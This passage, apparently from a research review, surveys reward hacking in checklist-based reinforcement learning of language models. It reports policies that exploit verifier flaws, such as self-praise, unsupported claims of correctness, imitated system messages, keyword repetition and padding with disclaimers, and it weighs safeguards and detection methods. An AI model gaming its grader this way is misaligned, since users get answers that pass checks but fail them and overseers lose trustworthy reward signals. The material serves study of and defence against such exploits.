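Three biases per dataset is weak evidence, since three things fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The pattern also doesn't hold between datasets. When the researchers changed the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3, the odds ratio was higher for the format bias on VerInstruct (0.88) than for the lexical bias on HealthBench (0.79), yet exploitation of the format bias started later, at step 316 rather than step 133. The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. The odds ratio may well matter, but it can't fully explain when exploitation starts.

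It also leaves out how often the policy produces the feature in the first place. The policy never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, and the researchers suspect that the rewarded features were too rare in its outputs there. Qwen3-4B was able to produce the rewarded tone, and did so 98.7% of the time when a prompt requested it. But the training prompts didn't request it, and GRPO can't reinforce a tone that the policy doesn't produce.

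The policy's ability to produce a feature seems to matter more after it has found the bias. In most runs, the share of responses with the feature grew by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The format bias on VerInstruct spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses. It was also the hardest feature for Qwen3-4B to produce on request, with a 66% success rate, compared with at least 95% for the others. A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier but didn't speed up this spread.

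CHERRL's biases are cruder than those of a real verifier. A bonus of 0.5 equals the reward for fully meeting two and a half items on a five-item checklist, and the policy can earn it without attempting the task. A real verifier usually gives false credit for one item at a time, and often only for text that at least resembles an answer. The experiments show how exploitation develops once the verifier has a strong, consistent flaw, but they provide less evidence about how common such flaws are.

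### Predicting which flaw comes first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) directly tested whether frequency matters. Its verifiers compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known correct answer and reply correct or incorrect, without using a checklist. Earlier work had shown that such verifiers sometimes accept responses that contain no mathematics, such as a bare symbol, an unsupported claim to be right, or text imitating a system message.

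A flaw like this can only spread if the policy writes the pattern and the verifier accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = (how often the policy produces it) × (how often the verifier accepts it).

Multiplying this by 256, the number of responses per training step in their runs, gives the expected number of rewards per step for the pattern at the start of training.

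Before fine-tuning, their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced one of these patterns in only 19 of about 175,000 responses. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers with 14 patterns mixed in, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so that every pattern was rare in one version and common in another. This let them change how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often the verifier accepted it.

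Across 36 GRPO runs with seven verifiers, the policy exploited a pattern in 12. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers following it had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest acceptance rate in only 6, and the highest production rate in only 2.

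In six more runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, choosing them so that the one with higher exposure was weaker on one of the two factors. They recorded their six predictions before training, and all were right. Two of the runs, both with a Qwen2.5-Math verifier, show how the factors trade off.

| Run | Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Accepted by the verifier | Expected rewards per step | Exploited first |
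|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim to be right, citing special expertise | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| 1 | Claim to be right, citing an unstated proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | Claim to be right, citing an unstated proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| 2 | Text imitating a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In the first run, the verifier accepted the losing pattern more often than the winning one, and in the second, the policy produced the losing pattern more often. Only the product of the acceptance and production rates was higher for the winning pattern in both runs.

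Exposure also predicted the timing fairly well. Doubling it from two rewards per step to four roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation, from about 138 to about 68. This makes sense if the policy needs a certain number of rewards to learn a pattern. In the main runs, between 234 and 804 responses with the first pattern had been rewarded before exploitation began.

A verifier's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One verifier had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, while the model it came from had 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate verifier in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one run. The more accurate verifier accepted a lone symbol as the answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. An accuracy test on ordinary answers can't reveal this weakness, because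 those answers are hardly ever a lone symbol.

#### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The policy learned to exploit the verifier in 12 runs, all of which used hard problems that the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in whether they used these hard problems or easy ones, which the original policy solved five to seven times in eight. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the verifier only in the run with hard problems. In the other five, it did so in neither run.

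GRPO's advantage formula offers an explanation. Suppose the verifier accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group. The average reward is then q, and an accepted response has an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

At the start of training, the vulnerable verifiers accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, so an accepted exploit pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

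The contrast between hard and easy problems is sharper when rejected exploits are counted too. A pattern that the verifier accepts 61% of the time scores much higher than the average response to a hard problem, so GRPO reinforces it. On an easy problem, where honest responses usually succeed, the same pattern scores slightly below average, so GRPO discourages it. However, the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

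For checklists, this suggests that an all-or-nothing reward is most vulnerable to exploitation on instructions where the policy rarely succeeds. If one of 32 responses exploits the verifier's errors to pass every item and the rest fail, that response gets the largest possible advantage, about 5.5. Averaging the item scores would usually reduce the effect of a single wrongly passed item. Nobody has repeated the experiment with checklists, so this is only an inference from the formula.

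#### One exploit can lead to another

Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but not which it exploits later. In four of the two-pattern runs, as in the first run in the table, the verifier accepted the pattern exploited first less often than the other pattern. In three of those four, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300.

At first, the verifier accepted about 21% of all responses, so both patterns did better than average and the more common one spread faster. Once that pattern made up most of each group, the average rose toward the pattern's acceptance rate. The policy could then gain only by switching to something the verifier accepted even more often. In the fourth run, the other pattern had already disappeared from the policy's responses, and the first pattern remained.

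Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to checklist rewards. The policy was small, and no run without seeded patterns led to exploitation. In the main runs, the patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a policy would normally see. In checklist grading, however, the policy may not need seeding. Even before training, GPT-4o-mini gave false credit on about 10% of the medical judgments, for ordinary-looking answers that a policy routinely writes. Such errors are also more varied than a fixed phrase, which would make it harder to measure how often the policy is exposed to them.

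### When the policy is its own verifier

In all of these experiments, the verifier's weights stay fixed, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing its responses. Dash and colleagues also studied Soft-SVeRL, a version of their method that uses the same weights to write and grade responses. This removes the need to run a second model, but training can then also raise the reward by making the grading more lenient.

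Suppose 60% of responses meet a checklist item, and the verifier accepts 90% of those that meet it and 30% of those that don't. The average grade is 0.66. If the responses improve until 70% meet the item, the average rises to 0.72. If the responses stay the same but the verifier starts accepting 50% of those that fail, the average rises to 0.74, which is a larger increase than the one from better responses.

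When the same weights generate and grade the responses, an update meant to improve the responses also changes the grading, and the reward doesn't distinguish better responses from more lenient grading. The model is probably overconfident about its own responses to begin with, and training can make its grading more lenient still. Dash and colleagues call the end point "always-yes collapse," in which the model answers yes to nearly every checklist item. All responses then get nearly the same reward, so the policy has almost nothing left to learn from.

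Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. Using a fixed copy of the initial policy as the verifier had not helped, but training the same weights as both policy and verifier made the model worse. A verifier that answered yes to everything would stop the policy from improving but would not make it worse, so most of the damage probably came while the grades were still drifting.

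#### Keeping the grades honest

Dash and colleagues combine four measures to prevent the collapse.

- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains as a verifier on a fixed set of responses with known yes/no labels. It earns a reward for matching the label, which ties its grading to something outside its own opinions.
- **Replay.** It also trains on recent responses of its own, labelled by its own votes. An item becomes a "yes" example if at least 75% of the votes are yes and a "no" example if at most 37.5% are. Anything in between is left out.
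- **Repeated votes.** The model grades each item several times, which makes both the reward and the replay labels less noisy.
- **A penalty for saying yes.** If a response fails at least one item, training discourages the yes votes that the response received.

The labelled examples and the replay complement each other. The labels are reliable, but they come from a fixed set of responses that may resemble the policy's output less as training goes on. Replayed responses stay close to what the policy currently writes, but their labels can be wrong in exactly the cases where the model is confidently lenient.

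The penalty discourages correct yes votes as well as lenient ones. If a response meets five of six checklist items, the penalty applies to the yes votes on those five and to any yes votes on the sixth. This may be why a smaller penalty worked better in the experiments, which ran for 100 steps.

| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
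| Same, with penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Same, with replay added | 76.27 |
| Same, with 8 votes instead of 3 | 77.02 |

Each change added less than a point, well within IFEval's sampling error of nearly two points, so the table can't show which of them mattered. The total gain of 3.1 points is somewhat more convincing, but still small compared with the 8.5 points the same policy gained in 200 steps with GPT-OSS-20B as a separate verifier.

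The experiments also don't show whether the safeguards prevent the collapse or only postpone it. The run that collapsed lasted 400 steps, while the stabilized runs that Dash and colleagues report lasted 100.

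## High scores on an incomplete checklist

A policy can also raise its reward without causing any grading errors. Suppose it answers the O. Henry request with a 200-word synopsis of the story about Daniel and Rose, whose secret evening jobs spoil their anniversary dinner. The synopsis centers on a struggling couple, keeps their names consistent, sets up the reversal, ends with it and avoids the word "poor". A verifier could defensibly grade all five items "Fully Met", because none requires the response to be a story.

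Under ACE-RL's formula, the missing 2,800 words lower the length reward to 0.69. The synopsis therefore gets a total reward of 0.85, which is higher than the 0.78 for the 4,500-word story with the guessable ending and the banned word.

RLCF's early policies sometimes wrote an overview instead of the response, and may have been exploiting a similar gap. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives no figures for how often this happened. The researchers added an item requiring a direct answer to every checklist, which suggests they blamed the checklists rather than the judge's grading.

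A more accurate verifier corrects grading errors but not missing checklist items. If no item requires a story, even a perfect verifier would reward the synopsis every time.

### The same judges with and without the checklist

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in their medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of their two training verifiers. The exploitation rate in that run had stayed low. For 500 prompts, the three models on their reference panel compared the trained policy's answer with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the checklist, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging without it.

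A majority vote produced a winner both with and without the checklist on 432 of the prompts. The trained policy won with the checklist and lost without it on 304 of these, and the reverse happened on 8.

The judges without a checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the changes for the same policy on HealthBench.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
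|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Overall quality fell in all four main runs. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. (The 0.95 figure differs slightly from the table's, apparently because only GPT-5.4 judged this comparison.) In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. GPT-OSS-120B, the better verifier, more than halved the loss in both subjects, but the policy trained with it in science still won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a checklist.

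### Rewarding presence more than absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists caused the remaining loss. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false. They had a language model classify 12,956 checklist items from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was on items that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on items that rewarded avoiding faults, such as medical errors or invented eligibility rules, and the rest fitted neither group.

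Over training, the share of presence items that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer. As the answers nearly tripled in length, they made more factual claims, including more false ones.

This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues say. Over training, responses that met more of a prompt's presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more claims (0.44). But any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The absence score hardly moved, so its lack of correlation with length isn't very informative either.

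The *share* of claims that were false had no correlation with presence items (−0.01), so the policy may have made more errors only because it made more claims. That alone could lower the factual correctness score, because the judges were instructed to score by the number of errors: 7 for none, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. If a tenth of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims scores 5 and an answer with 50 claims scores 1. Five false statements are still worse for a patient than two, but the longer answer also contains 45 true statements instead of 18.

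The instructions also told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it builds a preference about length into a test meant to measure quality independently.

### Experiments on the cause

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine and changed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on yes/no checklists scored by a weighted sum. The policy's score on HealthBench's ordinary checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a second set of physician-written criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

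The second set concerns whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in a long text.

The researchers measured the incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and grading them again. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, and a harmless paraphrase raised it by about the same amount. The policy could therefore raise its reward by adding material and would lose very little by dropping the most important advice.

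They then trained new policies with one change at a time.

| Reward during training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of items | 26.0 |
| Same, with the maximum response length halved | 27.1 |
| Same, with critical items weighted three times as heavily and needless tests penalized | 25.3 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only if every item in a group is met | 34.9 |
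| Same items, with one overall score from the judge | 36.7 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed the score, so length probably wasn't the underlying problem. Grouping the checklist items without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. The paper concludes that the weighted sum is the weak point, because a policy can offset a missed emergency with points from easy items.

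This is better evidence of a cause than the correlations, and it comes from three training runs per setting. But grouping the items left roughly two thirds of the loss. Missing items could account for much of the remaining loss, so the result is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. A checklist can omit something important and also let the policy sacrifice items it does include.

### Does the problem extend beyond medicine?

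The same study trained policies in three other domains. Two judges compared each policy with the original model without using a checklist. The figures are the percentages of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the *original* model.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | GPT-5.6-luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
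| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained policy and the other almost always preferred the original. A verdict without a checklist can evidently depend almost entirely on which judge is used. This is less of a concern for the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, because all three of their judges favored the original model, but all three also had the same instructions about long answers.

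In writing, the domain closest to ACE-RL, both judges preferred the checklist-trained policy almost every time. This fits human raters' preference for ACE-RL's version of Qwen3-4B and RLCF's gains on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where judges also work without a checklist. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why, but suggests that policies in this domain may work new material into the text instead of appending it.

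The checklists also differ. The medical ones average 26 items per prompt, many about facts the user didn't ask for, while ACE-RL's average between five and six. Users' own constraints often set limits or forbid things, which should give absence items more weight. ACE-RL also has a length reward, which penalizes small deviations from the target length mildly but large ones more heavily. If a response started at its target length and grew as much as the medical answers did, it would lose about 0.27 of its total reward, almost as much as it would lose by failing three out of five items.

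### Perfect checks of an incomplete list

In instruction following, the clearest cases of this problem come from training in which programs grade the responses. The reward is usually the share of the prompt's constraints that the response meets, which amounts to a yes/no checklist with almost no grading errors. But the checklist has no item for whether the response does the task.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model this way. The model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general conversation.

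One of their prompts is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, with added requirements for length, highlighting and keywords such as "shoulder" and "interview". The published output consists of the keywords in bold, repeated over and over, with no attempt at the calculation.

Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate responses against the prompts with the constraints removed, and the original model scored higher than the trained policy. This test is a little unfair to the trained policy. If a user wants each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best response will look strange to a judge who doesn't know that rule.

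In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained five small-model configurations with a similar reward and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each response answered the underlying request. Their experiment helps separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of training.

| Measure on IFBench, averaged over five configurations | Before training | After training |
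|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | 26.98 | 44.93 |
| Response quality (1–10) | 4.51 | 2.96 |

Quality fell by 1.26 points even where the response met the constraints both before and after training, so the constraints can't explain that decline. Where the response met the constraints only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points. A modified reward reduced that drop to 0.28 points, so most of it wasn't necessary to meet the constraints.

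In one of their examples, a user asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model defines all four but omits the markers, and its answer gets 5 out of 10 for quality. The trained policy lists the four words with a marker before each but doesn't define them. Its answer passes the check but gets 1 out of 10 for quality.

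These responses became shorter, from 485 to 152 tokens on average for the smallest policy without a thinking mode, whereas the medical answers became much longer. In medicine, extra text could raise the reward with little penalty, while here the policy could leave out the substance of the answer without lowering its reward. A penalty for long responses would not prevent failures like a four-word list of definitions.

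Released models show the same pattern. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version with additional reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. That training also covered other tasks, so the constraint rewards may not be the only cause. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 for quality. When the researchers added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the program's check but scored 2.00 for quality.

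A fuller checklist can detect some of this damage. Yoon and colleagues tested their policies on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, whose items cover the task as well as its format. Training on constraints alone improved results in only 14 of 45 comparisons. On ComplexBench, for instance, the Tülu policy's format score rose from 51.4 to 55.4, but its score for usefulness and factual accuracy fell from 58.9 to 50.0.

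A decline is less evident when the training checklists cover the task. RIFL's policy, trained on such checklists, improved on Arena-Hard. But an Arena-Hard judge also favored Wang and colleagues' self-praising policy, so the gain is only weak evidence against a decline.

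## Safeguards and what they achieve

Each safeguard works against a particular fault. For example, a program that counts exclamation points perfectly can't make up for a checklist that is missing an item about the invitation, and lengthening the checklist won't correct a verifier's miscounts. Fine-tuning the verifier on experts' labels corrects some wrong grades, and repeated sampling averages out random errors. Other safeguards add a second check on some items, change the checklist, or warn developers that the policy has stopped improving.

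### Programs for exact requirements

For some items, RLCF averages the judge's score with the result of a small program. A language model writes the program only when it is highly confident that code can check the item exactly.

A response that fails the program's check can therefore still get nearly half credit. If the judge gives every dragon-party invitation 95 without counting exclamation points, an invitation that exceeds the limit of five gets 47.5 instead of 97.5. With equal weights, it still beats an invitation that stays within the limit if it scores 60 points higher on the riddle, and training favors it.

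Letting the program overrule the judge would fix this example, but the program can be wrong too. In the Spanish translation example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, a generated program gave even the garbled text 100 on the item it checked, where the judge had given 0.

Taking the lower of the two scores might be safer, because a program could then remove credit but never add it. Both the invitation and the garbled text would get 0. In ACE-RL, this rule would also prevent half credit for a story that uses a banned word once. A faulty program could still reject good responses, so developers would have to test each program on known passes and failures first. The rule is an inference, since the RLCF experiments tested only averaging.

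The table shows how RLCF's two kinds of score affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on FollowBench. The figures are percentages of responses that met every constraint.

| Scores used in training | All types | Format constraints | Content constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Programs only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 55.2 |
| Both | 75.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

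Combining LLM judgments with model-written programs gave the best overall results, but the gain came from content constraints, which code can rarely check, so some of it may be noise. On format constraints, where programs should help most, the policy did better without programs. When training started from the base model, which had no instruction training, adding programs lowered the overall FollowBench score from 55.3 to 51.7 and the Arena-Hard score from 23.1 to 19.4. These results don't show that model-written programs reliably help, although the case for exact checks is strong in principle.

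### Fixed items for known faults

After early policies wrote overviews instead of answers, the RLCF researchers added one "universal" item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a tone that suits the context. Verifiers often pass compound items like this one when a response meets only part of them.

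Adding this item to the checklist could have helped with the 200-word synopsis, which earned 0.85 under ACE-RL's formula, more than the flawed 4,500-word story. Suppose it is the sixth item and the full story meets it. If the verifier grades the synopsis "Not Met", the synopsis's total reward falls to 0.76, below the story's 0.81. If the verifier grades it "Partially Met", the two rewards are nearly equal. The safeguard therefore depends on how the verifier uses the middle grade.

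In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compare training with and without the universal item, a comparison missing from the RLCF paper. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on general requests, using yes/no checklists written by people. Adding the item raised the Arena-Hard score from 52.4 to 53.8 and length-controlled AlpacaEval from 28.0 to 30.3, but lowered ordinary AlpacaEval from 46.4 to 44.4 and the score on held-out checklists from 61.0 to 59.4. An item that discourages padding could plausibly have these effects. None of the four scores measures how often a policy writes an overview instead of an answer.

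RIFL adds two yes/no items to every checklist. One requires a clean response "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires the last sentence to be complete. RIFL's reward is all-or-nothing, so a response that fails either item gets no reward. If the reward were a plain average over seven items (these two and five others), failing one of them would lower it by only a seventh.

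He et al. say that these items fully solved the problem in their experiments, but their evidence is qualitative. The repetitive response to the kindergarten teacher came from a policy trained without the items, while a policy trained with them wrote five jokes and stopped. All five jokes involve fruit or vegetables, although the teacher wanted them in only about half. The paper gives no count of such artifacts and does not compare benchmark scores with and without the items.

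It also doesn't say whether the items were in use when the policy that was trained with the original verifier kept rewriting the dragon invitation. If they were, they did little without a better verifier. Fixed items cover only faults that someone has already noticed. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, their policy found another within 20 steps.

### Checklists that change during training

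GRPO compares only responses to the same instruction within one training step, so a checklist can change between steps without making rewards incomparable. Rezaei and colleagues use this to add items as the policy changes. At each step, they sample responses from the current policy and from a control, which is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses and writes weighted yes/no items for differences that the checklist doesn't cover. After duplicates are merged, about eight new items are added to the original ones in the reward.

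They justify this with a bound on the error in the training update. If the user's true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted items, then

‖ideal update − actual update‖ ≤ S × (total weight of the unlisted items),

where S measures how sensitive the policy's log-probabilities are to changes in its weights. Moving a real requirement onto the checklist lowers the bound. But the argument assumes correct grades and new items that users would actually want. A preference that o3-mini invents doesn't lower the bound, and adding it to the reward introduces a new error.

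The results below are for general requests. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard figures are win rates.

| Checklist used in training | Held-out checklists | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Written by people, fixed | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Same, plus items from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
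| Same, plus items from pairs, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Adding items from pairs improved every score over the fixed checklist. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, falls to 2.4 after correcting for length, so much of it probably comes from longer answers. The single responses used for comparison came from the initial model, so the better result with pairs could come from comparing responses or from following the current policy.

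Some of the new items target padding, the kind of fault that the medical checklists missed. One requires the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration." But Rezaei and colleagues didn't track false credit during training, so their higher scores are only indirect evidence of less exploitation.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses changing checklists to train a deep research agent, and its judge gives the same three grades as ACE-RL's verifier. A model that has read relevant search results writes the first items for each question. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's responses and adds two kinds of items. Positive items reward useful content that the checklist doesn't yet cover, and negative items penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise.

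To keep the list short, the method deletes new items on which all responses get the same grade, ranks the others by the standard deviation of their grades, and keeps only the top ones. This ranking tends to discard items that separate decent responses from excellent ones, because an even split between the middle grade of 0.5 and the top grade of 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.25, compared with 0.5 for an even split between 0 and 1. Like DIVA's weights, the ranking can also favor an unclear item with erratic grades.

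Removing the changing checklist items lowered scores by up to two points on average across three benchmarks, and the gap widened over training. The benefit is modest given the extra work of writing items at every step. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't always lead to better benchmark results.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on ACE-RL because it replaced the GPT models with ACE-RL's verifier, Qwen3-8B, for both writing items and grading. After 1,000 steps, the agent averaged 58.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. A small verifier can evidently provide a useful three-level reward, at least on benchmarks graded by language models, though the reward also included separate scores for format, searching and citations.

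### Leaving out items at random

When the checklist is fixed, a trick that satisfies one item is rewarded at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each checklist from the reward at every step, always keeping at least three items. All responses in a group are scored on the same remaining items. The method needs no extra grading, because the verifier has already graded the full list.

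Randomly dropping checklist items doesn't change which responses lead on average, but it makes leads that come from only a few items less dependable. Suppose one response beats its group's average by 1 on a single item, and another beats it by 0.2 on each of five items, so both lead by a total of 1. If each item has a 50% chance of being dropped, the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first response and 0.22 for the second. Training should then progress more slowly toward tricks that work on one item than toward broad improvement. The researchers present this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

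They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science questions with yes/no grades from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded responses to two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Share of items dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
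|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the checklist items dropped. Stopping training without dropout at its peak would have kept a score of 67.5, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. So dropout is most useful when developers can't tell when to stop training.

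The same medical experiment also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to items on which responses differ. Its late average was 27.0, slightly worse than with ordinary training, but each condition had only one run. Yang and colleagues suggest that such weighting may concentrate on the items that the policy is learning to exploit. The same concern applies to Shao and colleagues' method, which keeps the items with the most varied grades.

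It is unclear whether dropout would suit ACE-RL. Its checklists have five or six items, so dropping half would leave about three, and the reward would often omit the item about the O. Henry ending.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues introduce the self-internalization gap, which compares how the policy writes with and without access to the checklist. It is meant to show, without a second verifier, when training should stop.

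For each of 300 test prompts, the researchers put the checklist in the policy's system prompt and sample ten responses. The same policy then computes two average log-probabilities per token for each response, one given the prompt and checklist and one given the prompt alone. The gap is

Δ = average of [log-probability given the prompt − log-probability given the prompt and checklist].

Suppose a response has an average log-probability of −0.9 per token with the checklist and −1.2 without it. The gap of −0.3 means that a typical token is only 74% as likely without the checklist. If training narrows the gap to −0.1, the figure rises to 90%, and the policy now writes by default much as it would with the checklist. If the gap later widens again, the policy has started to learn something else, which may be how to exploit the verifier.

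In four runs on medicine and science with yes/no grades, the gap correlated with the reference panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Both rise for much of training, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly so, while the gap peaked, at its closest to zero, in the middle of training. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward.

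For the larger policies, the method stopped exactly at the panel's peak with 14 billion parameters and 75 steps before it with 32 billion. Across the three sizes in medicine, stopping based on the gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward. Stopping based on the training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so even stopping at the wrong point made little difference in these runs.

The closing of the gap would be misleading if it happened because the responses written with the checklist got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in both runs with the weak verifier, and the panel's scores for those responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer responses don't explain the pattern either, since responses grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

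The more serious limit is that the gap measures only progress toward satisfying the checklist, even when the checklist is incomplete. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although judges without a checklist preferred the original model's answers. The method can reveal that the policy is exploiting the verifier, but it can't detect requirements missing from the checklist.

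A developer also has to train past the peak to recognize it, then return to a saved copy of the policy. The calculation doesn't use the verifier's grades, so it should work unchanged with a three-level reward, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built a detection agent, a language model with tools, to find when exploitation began in their CHERRL runs. The agent has access to each training step's prompts, responses, checklists and total scores, but not to the artificial bonus or the labels that mark when exploitation started.

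The agent first compares early responses with late ones and guesses what shortcut the policy may have learned. It then writes code to count the suspected feature, narrows down when the feature spread during training, and examines high-scoring examples. If the evidence supports the guess, the agent reports the training step at which the shortcut began and gives its reasons. Otherwise, it does not report a shortcut.

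The best version, which used Qwen3.5-plus, detected exploitation in all six runs.

| Training data and added bias | Reference step (range) | Agent's estimate | Error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 4 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 16 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 82 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 5 |
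| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 7 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 6 |

The errors total 120 steps, mostly from the format bias, which spread slowly and has no sharp starting point. They total only 11 when measured from the nearest end of each range. General coding agents also detected all six cases, but their errors totaled 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three.

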